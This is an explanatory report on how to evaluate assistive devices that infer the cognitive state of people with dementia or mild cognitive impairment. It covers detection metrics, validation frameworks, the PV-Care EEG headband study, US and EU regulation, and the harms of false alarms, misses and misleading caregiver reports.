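# Testing assistive systems that respond to a person's cognitive state in daily life, and what happens when they misjudge it

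## How these systems work and how a detector is scored

Some assistive devices use sensors to estimate a person's cognitive state and adjust their help to match. A tablet might shorten its instructions when its user seems overloaded, and a father's wristband might message his daughter when he grows agitated. The intended users are mostly people with dementia, mild cognitive impairment or a brain injury, who may need help when they are least able to ask for it. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures* traces the engineering idea, which is older than its use in care, to NASA in the 1990s. Researchers there used brain signals recorded during simulated aviation tasks to switch automation off, so that the operator had to stay engaged.

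A *cognitive state* is how a person's mind is working over seconds to hours, such as being attentive, overloaded or confused, or trying to recall a name. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (Kulkarni and Kuber, 2026) calls it a snapshot in time of someone's mental processes. The *condition* is the lasting impairment or illness behind the states. Two conditions that come up constantly in this field are mild cognitive impairment and dementia. Mild cognitive impairment is a stage between the expected decline of age and dementia, in which thinking has measurably worsened but the person still manages basic daily activities. *Assistive Intelligence* (Mohapatra and Ghaiumy Anaraky, 2026) defines dementia as a progressive syndrome that significantly impairs thinking, communication, mobility and the ability to do everyday tasks alone. In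 fluctuating cognition, attention, alertness or orientation rises and falls over minutes, hours or days, so the same person may follow a recipe at ten in the morning and not know the time of day at four.

### One morning in a kitchen

*HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cognitively impaired woman making instant coffee. She adds the powder and pours the hot water but never stirs, and later she picks up a fork to add sugar. She knows what she wants and has not asked for help. Suppose a small camera and a speaker sit above her counter.

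The camera runs continuously, but the software must divide its output into *decision windows*, each a stretch of sensor data from which the system makes one inference. The right length depends on the state being detected. In the systems that Kulkarni and Kuber reviewed, windows ranged from half a second for fast-changing measures of brain activity to thirty seconds for fatigue and sleep stages.

A camera records hands, cups and spoons, so a designer has to decide which pattern of these counts as confusion. In *Creating Affording Situations*, a 2017 paper on household objects that coach their users, a person making a hot drink appears confused when they fail to act or take a step that is not among the recommended ones. Someone who has paused to listen to the radio also meets this definition. Some errors also take time to show. Using a fork is an error immediately, but a missing stir is not,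 because the person might still get to it. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a skipped step as observable only once the person declares the task finished.

The *adaptive response* is what the system does because of the inferred state. It may prompt, simplify, stay silent or alert someone, usually a *care partner* (the relative, friend or worker who supports the person).

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes a working example of the whole sequence. A ceiling camera films the sink, and a tracking program locates the hands and the towel. A second program uses those positions to compute a probability for each possible state of the person and the washroom, including things a camera cannot record, such as how responsive the person is to prompts. A lookup table then gives the best action for those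 probabilities. COACH can keep watching, give a light prompt, give a more explicit one, add a video demonstration, or call in the care partner. The light prompt for the tap uses the person's name, reminds them that they are washing their hands, and asks whether they can turn the water on. The explicit one tells them to try turning the silver knobs.

Other systems follow fixed rules instead of using probabilities. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* defines the terms researchers use for the parts of just-in-time adaptive interventions (health programs that fit their support to a person's changing state). A decision point is a time when the program picks an option. A tailoring variable is the information it uses to pick, and the decision rule is the set of if-then statements that connects that information to the option.

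Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-supported just-in-time adaptive intervention delivered by a socially assistive robot*, give full rules for adjusting the memory and attention exercises that a robot leads for older adults with mild cognitive impairment. After each block of tasks, or every five to ten minutes, the software records accuracy, response time, requests for help, hesitation and signs of fatigue in a list called a user-state vector. The tasks may get harder only after two blocks in a row with accuracy of at least 80%, answers within the target time and no more than mild distress. They get easier, or the instructions get simpler, if accuracy falls below 60%, answers take more than one and a half times the target time, the person asks for help twice in a block, or fatigue or frustration reaches a moderate level. A language model words the encouragement but cannot change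 the decision. Yan and colleagues describe the cut-offs as practical starting points based on expert consensus and do not claim that they are clinically valid.

In the kitchen example, the speaker plays a prompt telling her that she is making coffee and that a spoon is in the drawer. She looks round for the voice, stops, and puts the fork down. All of this falls into the next decision window. Engineers call this a loop because the system's response changes the behaviour from which it makes its next inference. If the voice startled her, her pause may look like more confusion and set off another prompt.

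A loop like this involves several claims, and each needs its own evidence. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, distinguishes between them, writing mainly about pilots, but the distinctions also apply in the kitchen. It is an observation that her hands have been still for twenty seconds, an inference that she has lost track of the task, and a forecast that she will leave the coffee unfinished if nobody steps in. Whether a spoken prompt would help her is a separate question. Vogl also counts deliberate inaction as a proper response, so silence may be right even when the inference is correct, for instance because she is about to sort it out herself.

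### State, episode and condition

The episode with the fork lasts a few seconds. To help, a system has to infer a momentary state, and an inference that arrives two minutes later is of very little use.

An *episode* is a period during which a state holds, such as an hour of agitation before supper. A single moment is weak evidence of an episode. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, interviewed caregivers and practitioners, who recognized disorientation largely by patterns such as repeated questions, repeated phone calls, waiting for a meal at the wrong hour, and being up at night. The disorientation could return several times in a day, sometimes soon after a successful reminder. Designers of an episode detector therefore have to decide when an episode starts and ends, and whether two bouts ten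 minutes apart count as one episode or two.

The underlying condition changes over months or years. *Real-Time Smartphone Monitoring Assessments as a Cognitive Biomarker of Alzheimer Disease* is the protocol for a project that combines data the phone collects in the background with cognitive tests and self-reported symptoms. The project's long-term aim is an app that detects changes such as the move from independence to needing supervision. Such an app could correctly detect that a woman has declined since the spring but not help determine whether she is confused now. Conversely, a bad week after an infection can look like long-term decline to anyone who compares only two dates.

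### What the sensors measure

*Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2026) divides the hardware into wearable sensors and sensors placed in the home. Mohapatra and Ghaiumy Anaraky also discuss speech and records of device use, which can be collected with just a microphone or a phone.

| Sensor family | What it records |
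| --- | --- |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrical activity of the brain, through electrodes on the scalp |
| Heart and skin signals | Pulse, from a light sensor on the skin; skin temperature; how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with stress |
| Eye and head movement | Where the gaze rests and for how long, pupil width, blinks, turns of the head |
| Motion and door sensors | Movement in a room, an opened door, weight on a bed or chair; radar can also pick up breathing |
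| Speech | Choice of words, pauses, tone of voice, repeated questions |
| Logs of device use | Which devices a person uses and when, and which ones they have stopped using |

The practical trade-off is between precision and effort. A wristband is worn by one known person, who has to keep it on and charged. A motion sensor on the wall requires no effort from the people in the home, but on its own it cannot distinguish a woman from her husband.

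None of these instruments measures confusion, or any other cognitive state, directly. As Vogl points out, the same bodily signal may reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise, extra effort or a fault in the sensor. Adding sensors helps less when their errors have a common cause. For example, a brisk walk to the front door raises the pulse, dampens the skin and shakes the wristband, and a program that treats these as three independent signs of agitation will greatly overestimate the probability that the person is agitated.

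### Kinds of system in 2026

Prompting tablets are the simplest kind. Dementia makes it harder to start an activity and to keep track of its steps, and a well-timed instruction can help with both (Cannings, Brookman and colleagues, 2024, *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia*). Some prompting systems use sensors to detect which step the person has reached. Others wait for the user to press "next" and infer nothing about the user's cognitive state. A reminder system may also keep the care partner informed and leave the interpretation to them, as in *Remindful* (2026).

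Smart glasses can carry a camera and speak to the wearer. In *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia*, Elton (2026) watched a 71-year-old woman make tea while her CrossSense glasses told her that the kettle had boiled and where to find the milk. *Multimodal Wearable Fall Risk Assessment for Independent People Living with Dementia* (Orobor, 2026) presents a design for glasses that are closer to the subject of this report, because they infer the wearer's attention from motion data and warn of hazards only when attention is reduced. *Beyond Reactive Assistance* (Liu and Gowda, 2026) describes PV-Care, an experimental system that offers spoken help according to the state it infers from an EEG headband.

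Agitation-alert systems message the care partner, ideally before the agitation is obvious. BESI, which Kadem and colleagues describe, monitors pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature for early signs. Attention-steered hearing aids, which are still being studied, would use brain signals to identify which of several talkers the wearer is listening to and make that voice louder.

Not every assistive product labelled "AI" infers a cognitive state. *Innovation by Design* (De Poli, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) lists the five finalists of the Longitude Prize on Dementia, a £1 million competition for assistive technology. The descriptions mention learning a person's habits, recognizing objects, showing reminders, watching daily patterns and anticipating falls, but none mentions detecting a cognitive state.

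### The two-by-two table

Scoring a detector requires a *reference standard*, an independent measure of the person's state to compare its inferences with, such as the judgment of a trained observer watching video. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the kitchen device has made 1,000 inferences, one per decision window, and that according to the reference standard the woman had lost track of what she was doing in 50 of those windows.

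| | State present | State absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System acts | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| System does not act | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In the 95 *false alarms*, the system acted when the state was absent. In the 10 *misses*, the system did not act when the state was present. Four common measures can be calculated directly from the table.

- Sensitivity is the share of windows with the state present in which the system acts: 40 / 50 = 80%.
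- Specificity is the share of windows with the state absent in which it does not act: 855 / 950 = 90%.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of its detections that are right: 40 / 135, or about 30%.
- Accuracy is the share of all windows that it gets right: (40 + 855) / 1,000 = 89.5%.

Accuracy, the figure most readers would ask for first, is nearly worthless here. A device that never acts would be right in the 950 windows where nothing was wrong. Its accuracy would be 95%, higher than the working device's, but its sensitivity would be zero.

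The low positive predictive value comes from the rarity of the state. If *p* is the share of windows in which the state is present, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 5%, the positive predictive value is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), the same 30% as before. If a tester runs the same device on recordings in which the woman has lost the thread half the time, the value rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, even though the device's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. A positive predictive value therefore means little unless the tester also reports how common the state was in the test.

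People use "false alarm rate" for two different fractions. In the table, 95 of the 950 windows without the state produced a false alarm, which is 10%. But 95 of the 135 alarms were false, which is 70%, and the woman at the counter would notice this second figure.

A detector's score also depends on what the tester counts. If a confused spell lasts two minutes and the decision window is four seconds, the spell fills 30 windows. A system that acts in three of them has a sensitivity of 10% by windows, even though it caught the episode. Wang and colleagues use a stricter step-by-step score, in which only the step where an error first becomes observable is a positive, so any later alarm counts as false. They also classify each first alarm as early, on target, late or missed, which separates useful warnings from those that come too late to help.

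### The area under the ROC curve

Most detectors estimate a probability, and the system acts when that estimate exceeds an *action threshold*. Suppose the table above came from a threshold of 0.5. At 0.8, the same detector might catch only 25 of the 50 windows it should catch, but give 19 false alarms instead of 95. Sensitivity would fall to 50%, while specificity would rise to 98% and positive predictive value to 57%.

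A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of state-absent windows that produce a false alarm, with one point for each threshold. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) is the chance that the detector gave a randomly chosen state-present window a higher probability than a randomly chosen state-absent window, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

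Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two windows with the state present, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three windows without it. Matching each window from the first group with each from the second gives six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores in the second group and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the area under the ROC curve is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The area under the ROC curve depends only on ranking, so it does not change when the state becomes rarer and cannot be used to tell how many alarms in a real kitchen would be false. It can also ignore timing. Wang and colleagues compute theirs from the highest probability a monitor gives at any scored step of a task, so a monitor whose probability peaks at the last step can have the same area as one that peaks when the woman first uses the fork.

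## Stating what the system detects, for whom, and what it then does

A test of an assistive system needs a claim that a bad result would contradict. "Our device supports people with dementia in their daily lives" does not qualify, because its makers could go on saying it after almost any result. For the kitchen device with the camera and the speaker, a testable claim might read:

> When a person with mild or moderate dementia makes a hot drink alone in their own kitchen, the camera above the counter detects that they have lost track of the task, and within ten seconds the speaker states the next step once.

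This statement specifies the cognitive state, the people, the place, the sensor, the system's response and the longest tolerable delay, each of which determines part of the test.

The state needs a definition that an observer can apply to a video without seeing the device's output. "Lost track" might mean that for twenty seconds the person does nothing towards making the drink, or uses the wrong object, unless they are clearly busy with something else. Without that exception, both the device and the observer would wrongly count the woman who has paused to listen to the radio as confused.

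"Mild or moderate dementia" defines whom to recruit and, for later readers, whom the result does not cover. The claim should also list impairments that interfere with the equipment, such as a tremor that changes the hand movements the camera records, or hearing loss that prevents someone from hearing a spoken prompt. "Alone in their own kitchen" rules out both a laboratory with labelled cupboards and a kitchen where a husband is reaching across the counter. The tester should also note the sensor's model, mounting position and software version, since an update can change the result.

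The delay is easy to underestimate. Suppose the device uses four-second decision windows, starts a new one every two seconds, and speaks only after three positive inferences in a row. If a window comes out positive only when it lies wholly inside the confused spell, the first positive window ends four to six seconds after the spell begins, and the third after eight to ten. Choosing and playing the prompt takes another 1.5 seconds, for a total of 9.5 to 11.5 seconds. The device would exceed its ten-second limit in about three spells out of four, even if every inference were right.

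The claim leaves out the word "helps", which needs a test of its own.

### Why a signal is not a state

Suppose the father's wristband shows his pulse rising from 70 to 105 beats a minute at five in the afternoon. He may be stressed, or he may have climbed the stairs, have hip pain, or have used an asthma inhaler that speeds up the heart. But donepezil, a common drug for Alzheimer's disease, can slow the heart, so a man who has just started taking it may be agitated even though his pulse looks calm.

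The wristband can measure his pulse correctly and still be wrong about whether he is agitated. In an invented example, his pulse rises sharply 60 times in one week: 35 times from walking or stairs, 10 from pain, 5 from the inhaler and 10 from agitation. The wristband measures every rise correctly, but if it messages his daughter about agitation each time, it is right 10 times out of 60, or 17%. A more precise pulse sensor would not change that figure. A motion sensor that detects when he climbs stairs, or a record of when he used the inhaler, might raise it. Pain is harder to separate, because pain can cause agitation. A message that he is agitated would then be correct, but if his daughter responded by playing his favourite music, she would have missed the pain in his hip.

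According to *Women's Health Wearables*, reduced heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats), broken sleep and a fall in activity can mean different things depending on the wearer's reproductive stage and clinical context.

A written claim about what the system detects needs to list other possible causes of the same signal, and the test has to include them. For example, if a tester compares agitated spells only with quiet sitting, a system that detects just movement will score very well.

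### The V3 framework

Manufacturers often answer this worry by saying that their sensor is "validated". *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* points out that the word has several meanings. In the pharmaceutical industry it may mean compliance with quality rules for trials, manufacturing and laboratories. Some people use it for the quality of the measurement, and others for checks that a product meets its specifications and fulfils its purpose. Someone who hears that a headband is clinically validated should ask what its makers compared with what.

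Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, divided validation into the three parts named in the title. The Digital Medicine Society, a professional body, developed the framework to bring together definitions already in use among engineers, regulators and clinicians, according to *Verification, analytical validation and clinical validation (V3) of wearable dosimeters*, which applies it to wearable light sensors. As *Women's Health Wearables* explains the parts, verification tests whether the device captures the signal accurately, analytical validation tests whether the algorithm derives the intended measure correctly, and clinical validation tests whether that measure represents a relevant state in the intended population.

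Engineers can verify the confusion detector without involving people with dementia. They can place cups and a dummy hand at known positions, film them in morning glare and under a weak lamp, and check the recorded positions, the dropped frames and the clock.

Analytical validation needs people because it tests the step from raw data to a measure. Suppose the software measures the time since the person last took a step in making the drink. Two observers can time the same pauses on video with stopwatches, and the tester can compare their times with the software's. If the times agree to within a second, the software measures pauses well.

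Clinical validation tests whether a long pause means confusion in people with dementia who are making drinks at home. It can fail even when the first two steps succeed, because some people make coffee slowly without being confused. The father's wristband has the same problem, since it measures pulse faultlessly but has a 17% success rate for agitation.

In many recent systems, a neural network takes in the raw signal and outputs the name of a state without first measuring something like the length of a pause. Analytical and clinical validation then largely merge into one comparison, whose result depends on how the researchers decided which state was present. V3 also does not cover what the system does after the measurement.

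### PV-Care's claim and its evidence

Liu and Gowda's PV-Care system, published in September 2026, infers a person's cognitive state directly from signals in this way. It is meant to give people with mild cognitive impairment spoken help in daily life without their having to ask.

The wearer puts on a Muse headband, a commercial four-channel EEG device, to which Liu and Gowda have attached a small camera. A neural network classifies each four-second window of the EEG signal as Resting, Learning or Memory Recall. Resting triggers no response, but either of the other two states makes a large language model start talking through the wearer's earphones. For Learning, the model explains things in front of the camera. For Memory Recall, it also receives a log of recent activities and offers reminders or a route home. If the wearer does not answer within ten seconds, the system tries again, making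 up to three attempts before it waits for the headband's next trigger. The voice can imitate a relative's because Liu and Gowda expect people with mild cognitive impairment to trust a familiar voice more.

A person can be in either of the two trigger states, learning or recalling, without needing help. Someone absorbed in the newspaper is learning, and someone telling an old story at dinner is recalling, but both would probably prefer the earphones to stay quiet. The network also has no fourth category for other activities, so it has to classify frying an egg, for example, as Resting, Learning or Memory Recall.

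What the network learned to detect depends on how Liu and Gowda produced their examples. Each volunteer completed one session in a fixed order: three minutes of rest with eyes open, five minutes of a learning task, three minutes of rest, five minutes of a recall task, and three minutes of rest. In the learning task, volunteers watched a news video and studied its highlighted text. In the recall task, they memorized pairs of faces and backgrounds, then saw a background and picked the face paired with it. Liu and Gowda stored the signal as Memory Recall when the volunteer picked correctly.

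PV-Care is meant to help a person who is standing at a crossroads and failing to remember the way home, but the network's examples of recall come from successful attempts. The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to memory. Watching a video, looking at still pictures and choosing an answer, and sitting idle involve different eye and hand movements, and electrodes on the forehead easily pick up eye movements. The network may be distinguishing the states partly by these movements. A control task with the same pictures and choices but nothing to remember would help to show whether it is, but Liu and Gowda do not report one.

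Every volunteer wore a 64-channel laboratory EEG system along with the headband, and the dataset includes headband data only from periods when the laboratory recordings showed distinguishable patterns for the three states. This is a reasonable way to check that volunteers were doing the task, but it removes ambiguous stretches that can't be filtered out this way at home, where people will wear only the headband.

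Liu and Gowda ran three separate tests.

In the first, with 30 healthy people, the network classified 80.4% of windows correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing among three states. Neighbouring windows overlapped by half, which can inflate the score if researchers do not split the data carefully between training and testing. Nine other networks scored between 66.5% and 78.6% on the same data. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 66.7% to 95.8%, so one window in three was wrong for the volunteer with the lowest accuracy. A buyer cannot know beforehand where in that range they will fall.

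The second test assessed the dialogue. Liu and Gowda generated 50 conversations from the same prompt, about drinks on a table, and ten healthy people rated all of them. Average ratings for appropriate guidance, effective explanation, factual accuracy and relevance were between 4.6 and 4.8 out of 5. Since the prompt never varied, these ratings don't measure the quality of a conversation that starts because the headband was wrong.

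Only the third test involved people resembling the intended users. Sixty volunteers took the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a 30-point screening test on which lower scores mean greater impairment, and Liu and Gowda selected 20 who scored between 18 and 25. In a controlled setting, these 20 wore the prototype during two guided tasks, one for Learning and one for Memory Recall. On a form, they then rated it 4.7 out of 5 for comfort, 4.8 for ease of use and 4.9 for willingness to use it in daily life. Liu and Gowda report no accuracy for the EEG network in this group and leave task completion, response time, errors and the number of prompts needed to later studies.

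| Part of the claim | What PV-Care is for | What Liu and Gowda tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Learning or trying to remember something in daily life | Watching a news video; correctly matching faces to backgrounds |
| People | People with mild cognitive impairment | 30 healthy people for the EEG network and 10 for the dialogue; 20 people with MoCA scores of 18 to 25 for opinions of the prototype |
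| Places | Home and the street | One seated session for the EEG network; a controlled setting for the prototype |
| Sensor | A four-channel headband on its own | The same headband, with data pre-selected by a 64-channel system |
| Response | Spoken help that suits the moment | Ratings of 50 conversations about drinks; ratings after two guided tasks |
| Delay | "Timely", with no limit in seconds | About one millisecond for the network to classify a window; no figure for the whole chain from brain signal to speech |

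The most serious mismatch is in the row for people, and Liu and Gowda address it. They call the EEG experiment an initial feasibility study and say they chose healthy volunteers, who perform the tasks more reliably, because this also makes the recording easier to control. They cite earlier research in which the EEG of people with mild cognitive impairment still differed between states. They argue that the same network design can be retrained or fine-tuned for its intended users, given suitable data.

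Retraining the network for people with poor memory is a reasonable plan, since engineers often retrain networks for new populations. But the retrained network would be a new detector with an unknown accuracy, which could be higher or lower than 80.4%. Retraining would also run into the difficulty that led Liu and Gowda to use healthy volunteers. People with poor memory will produce fewer correct matches, so the same labelling rule will yield fewer examples of recall, and those examples will come from their better moments.

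The EEG results do support the claim that, in healthy people sitting still, a four-channel headband can distinguish rest, watching an informative video and a face-matching task about 80% of the time, using pre-selected four-second windows. That is a respectable result for four electrodes, but it is far from showing that the system can detect when someone at a crossroads has forgotten the way home.

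### How the stated purpose decides the legal demands

The wording of the claim also has legal consequences. American and European law both classify these products largely by their intended use, so two identical headbands can face different rules if their makers claim different uses.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its non-binding guidance of 6 January 2026, *General Wellness* (2026), sets out which low-risk products it does not intend to hold to device requirements. The maker must intend the product only for general wellness, which includes stress management and "mental acuity", and may claim that it improves concentration, problem-solving or the ability to follow instructions. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that software intended solely for a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to any disease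 is not legally a device, whereas for hardware with the same purpose the FDA merely chooses not to enforce the rules.

A product falls outside the FDA's wellness policy if its labelling, advertising or screens refer to specific diseases, or if its alerts recommend specific clinical action. The FDA makes an exception for claims about healthy lifestyle choices, so a sleep and exercise tracker may claim to help with "living well with anxiety". That exception would be hard to apply to a system that prompts someone to pick up a spoon. A system sold to monitor agitation in people with dementia, or to help people with mild cognitive impairment remember, would therefore almost certainly fall outside the policy, and its maker would have to assess it as a possible medical device.

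This gives makers a reason to describe their products vaguely. The claim "sharpens your focus" faces fewer legal requirements than "detects confusion in people with dementia", though the second is far more useful to a tester. The FDA warns that coverage by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

Two sets of European Union rules can apply to the same system. The Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), covers hardware and software that the manufacturer intends for medical purposes. These include monitoring a disease and compensating for a disability, which fairly describes much of what a prompting system does. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May,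 describe two ways a system can fall into that class.

The first route is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product requires assessment by an outside body. Medical software that monitors bodily processes or informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally requires one. Other medical software often falls into the lowest device class, where the manufacturer does the assessment, so it is not high-risk by this route.

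The second route is a list of uses in an annex to the Act. One of these is emotion recognition, which means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data (data about the body or behaviour, such as voice or heart rate). Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) therefore treat a smartwatch that monitors whether its wearer is sad, curious, happy or bored as high-risk, even if nobody else sees the result, but not a car system that detects a drowsy driver. The Commission justifies its caution about emotion recognition partly on the grounds that, as in the example of the father's pulse, these systems have limited reliability and lack specificity, and the expression of emotion varies even within one person.

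The draft's examples of what is and isn't covered don't include confusion, overload or trying to remember. The Commission wants "emotions or intentions" understood broadly and names frustration as an emotion, so a tablet that infers frustration from a user's face is probably covered, while one that infers tiredness from the same face is not. Agitation is close to the Commission's examples of anger and aggressive mood. "Intentions" could even cover a kitchen camera that infers from a woman's movements that she means to make coffee, if those movements count as biometric data. A system that estimates a person's lasting condition may be covered under another item on the list. The Commission's example there is software that uses gait to sort patients into early and advanced stages of disease.

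The same headband could therefore fall under several entries in the table. The entries are based on a plain reading of the texts, and a regulator might disagree with them.

| Stated purpose | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Improves your concentration" | General wellness, if the risk is low | Probably not a medical device; concentration is not among the Commission's examples of emotions |
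| "Shows when you are frustrated, to help you relax" | General wellness, as stress management | Emotion recognition, so high-risk |
| "Helps people with mild cognitive impairment remember" | Outside the wellness policy; possibly a medical device | Probably a medical device; high-risk if it needs outside assessment |

A separate ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions has applied since February 2025, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. A care home's lounge is a workplace for its staff, so the maker of a camera that detects agitation there should state that the camera is used to make inferences only about residents.

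As of December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include emotion recognition, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Makers will then have to state their system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The technical standards meant to show them how to comply are late, and only one, on quality management, had appeared by October.

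The Commission's guidelines and the treatment of medical devices could both still change. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, with the final version due by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform that would make the device rules the primary framework for medical devices, as the law firm Taylor Wessing describes in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, warned in September in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform, then still a proposal, could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

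The postponement left in place the Act's transparency duties for AI that interacts directly with people, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Makers of such systems must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A maker selling PV-Care in Europe today would have to meet that duty for a wearer with a poor memory who hears what sounds like a daughter's voice.

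## What happens to a person whose state is misjudged

A system that misjudges a person's state can give help they don't need, fail to help when they do need it, give help meant for a different state, or send a wrong report to a care partner or clinician. Researchers have observed a few of the resulting harms and deliberately produced one or two in experiments, but most of the serious ones are supported only by argument so far.

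### Help that is not needed

The most detailed record of wrong prompts comes from a test of COACH, a system that prompts people through handwashing. Mihailidis and colleagues tested it on six residents of a Toronto care home who had moderate or severe dementia. Each resident washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, with COACH switched off and on in alternating two-week phases. A trained rater then judged every prompt from the videos.

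COACH gave 147 prompts when the person had made an error and 152 when they had not, so its positive predictive value was 49%. The study planned 120 washes with COACH on, so there was an average of more than one unneeded prompt per planned wash. Most of the unneeded prompts (107) were for using the soap, and 59 of those came after the person had finished all the steps, usually while they were drying their hands. COACH often correctly detected that the washing was complete, but over the next several seconds its estimate shifted back towards unwashed hands until it triggered a prompt.

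Some participants became irritated or confused by wrong prompts. Three told the voice that they had already done the step, and one woman often asked what she had done and then told it to shut up. Participants who were confused or frustrated were less likely to finish the task when later prompts were correct. This was observed on video without a comparison group, and the people who were most easily confused may also have moved in ways that set off more false alarms. Still, it suggests that a wrong prompt can make a person less willing to follow the next one.

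### Help that does not come

COACH missed 18 of the 165 errors that participants made, or 11%. After a miss, the person usually could not complete the rest of the task alone, even if COACH later prompted correctly. Misses caused less frustration than false alarms but reduced independence more, because they often ended with COACH calling the caregiver.

That caregiver was watching discreetly from the corridor. In an ordinary home, there might be nobody to call. Mihailidis and colleagues hope that such devices will free relatives from constant supervision, but the more a relative relies on the device, the more harm a miss can do. If a woman's husband has gone to the shops because the kitchen device is on, nobody is there when it fails to detect that she has put an empty pan on the hob. No study described here has recorded an injury of this kind.

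The absence of an alert can also mislead someone who is not with the person. *Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia* (Farina, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 reports on systems that detect agitation. In one study, the system detected only 54% of the agitation events that people reported. In another, data were missing 52% of the time. A daughter who receives no message may conclude that her father is calm when the system missed the episode or the wristband's battery was dead. An app that shows "no data" separately from "no agitation" would at least prevent the mistake caused by a dead battery.

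### Help for the wrong state

Suppose a PV-Care wearer is standing at a crossroads trying to remember the way home, and the headband's network classifies her brain signal as Learning instead of Memory Recall. The voice in her earphones starts explaining the shopfront in front of her. She needed help, and now she has a distraction to deal with as well. A scorer would count this mistake twice, as a false alarm for Learning and a miss for Memory Recall.

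Other errors of this kind don't appear in the score. When the father's agitation comes from his painful hip and his daughter responds with music, the case still counts as a hit in the two-by-two table. To find such cases, a tester has to record what the person needed as well as what state they were in.

COACH could make a related mistake. If someone touched the taps without turning them, it might treat the water as on and prompt for the wrong step. Mihailidis and colleagues scored only hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. Their results don't show how often COACH made this mistake or how it affected people, so the case against this kind of error rests on reasoning.

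### A wrong report: the Remindful home study

In April 2026, Joy Lai and Alex Mihailidis published *Remindful*, a study of a reminder system in two homes. Tablets in different rooms show and speak reminders about things such as meals, medicines and appointments. The person with dementia can press Done, Do Later or Not Done. The care partner sees missed reminders in a daily report and longer-term patterns in a summary.

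The system doesn't infer a cognitive state, and its reports contained no claims about decline. But another system might try to infer decline from this kind of log of prompts and responses, and this study also includes interviews that explain what was logged.

| | House | Apartment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care partner | Granddaughter, in a multigenerational household | Wife, with help from her brother, who lived elsewhere |
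| Duration | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Reminders delivered | 144 | 979 |
| Reminders acknowledged | 120 (83%) | 252 (26%) |
| Delivered per day | 5.1 | 17.5 |
| Acknowledged per day | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The two households acknowledged almost the same number of reminders a day, and their acknowledgement percentages differ mainly because the apartment received more than three times as many reminders. A program that treated the percentage as a sign of how well someone was coping would rate the man in the house as doing well and the man in the apartment as failing at three tasks out of four. If it flagged anyone who acknowledged less than half of their reminders, it would flag the man in the apartment.

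Many of the apartment's 727 unacknowledged reminders had ordinary explanations. The schedule followed an ideal routine that the household didn't keep, and the man sometimes did a task after its reminder had disappeared from the screen. The couple were often out at appointments or delayed on the way home. When a reminder went unacknowledged, his wife couldn't tell whether the tablet was broken, he didn't want to respond, or he had pressed too late. She sometimes corrected the record because she knew he had done the task.

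The equipment also caused problems. Some reminders came at the wrong time after the clocks changed, and at least one bedroom tablet didn't work. The man in the house found the buttons too small for his finger. At first he didn't realize the voice was addressing him, and his granddaughter wondered if he thought it was the television. He responded better once the prompts included his name. Until then, a program analyzing the log might have counted him as failing tasks he didn't know he'd been asked to do.

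The house's 83% figure is no more reliable, because the man sometimes pressed Done without doing the task, and other members of the household often noticed reminders and acted on them. A program that relied on this figure could miss a real decline.

Lai and Mihailidis don't give a count for each cause, so some of the missed reminders may well have reflected real difficulty, but no one can tell which ones from the log alone.

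A false trend would be even more persuasive than a low percentage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a man's reminders appear in the bedroom and he acknowledges 26% in every room. If the bedroom tablet fails at the start of the second month, his recorded rate drops to 13%. A monthly report would show his engagement with daily routines falling by half. His doctor, seeing this alongside a slightly lower memory score, might change his medicine or advise his wife not to leave him alone. Each step is plausible, but the study reports no case of anyone acting on a false report of decline.

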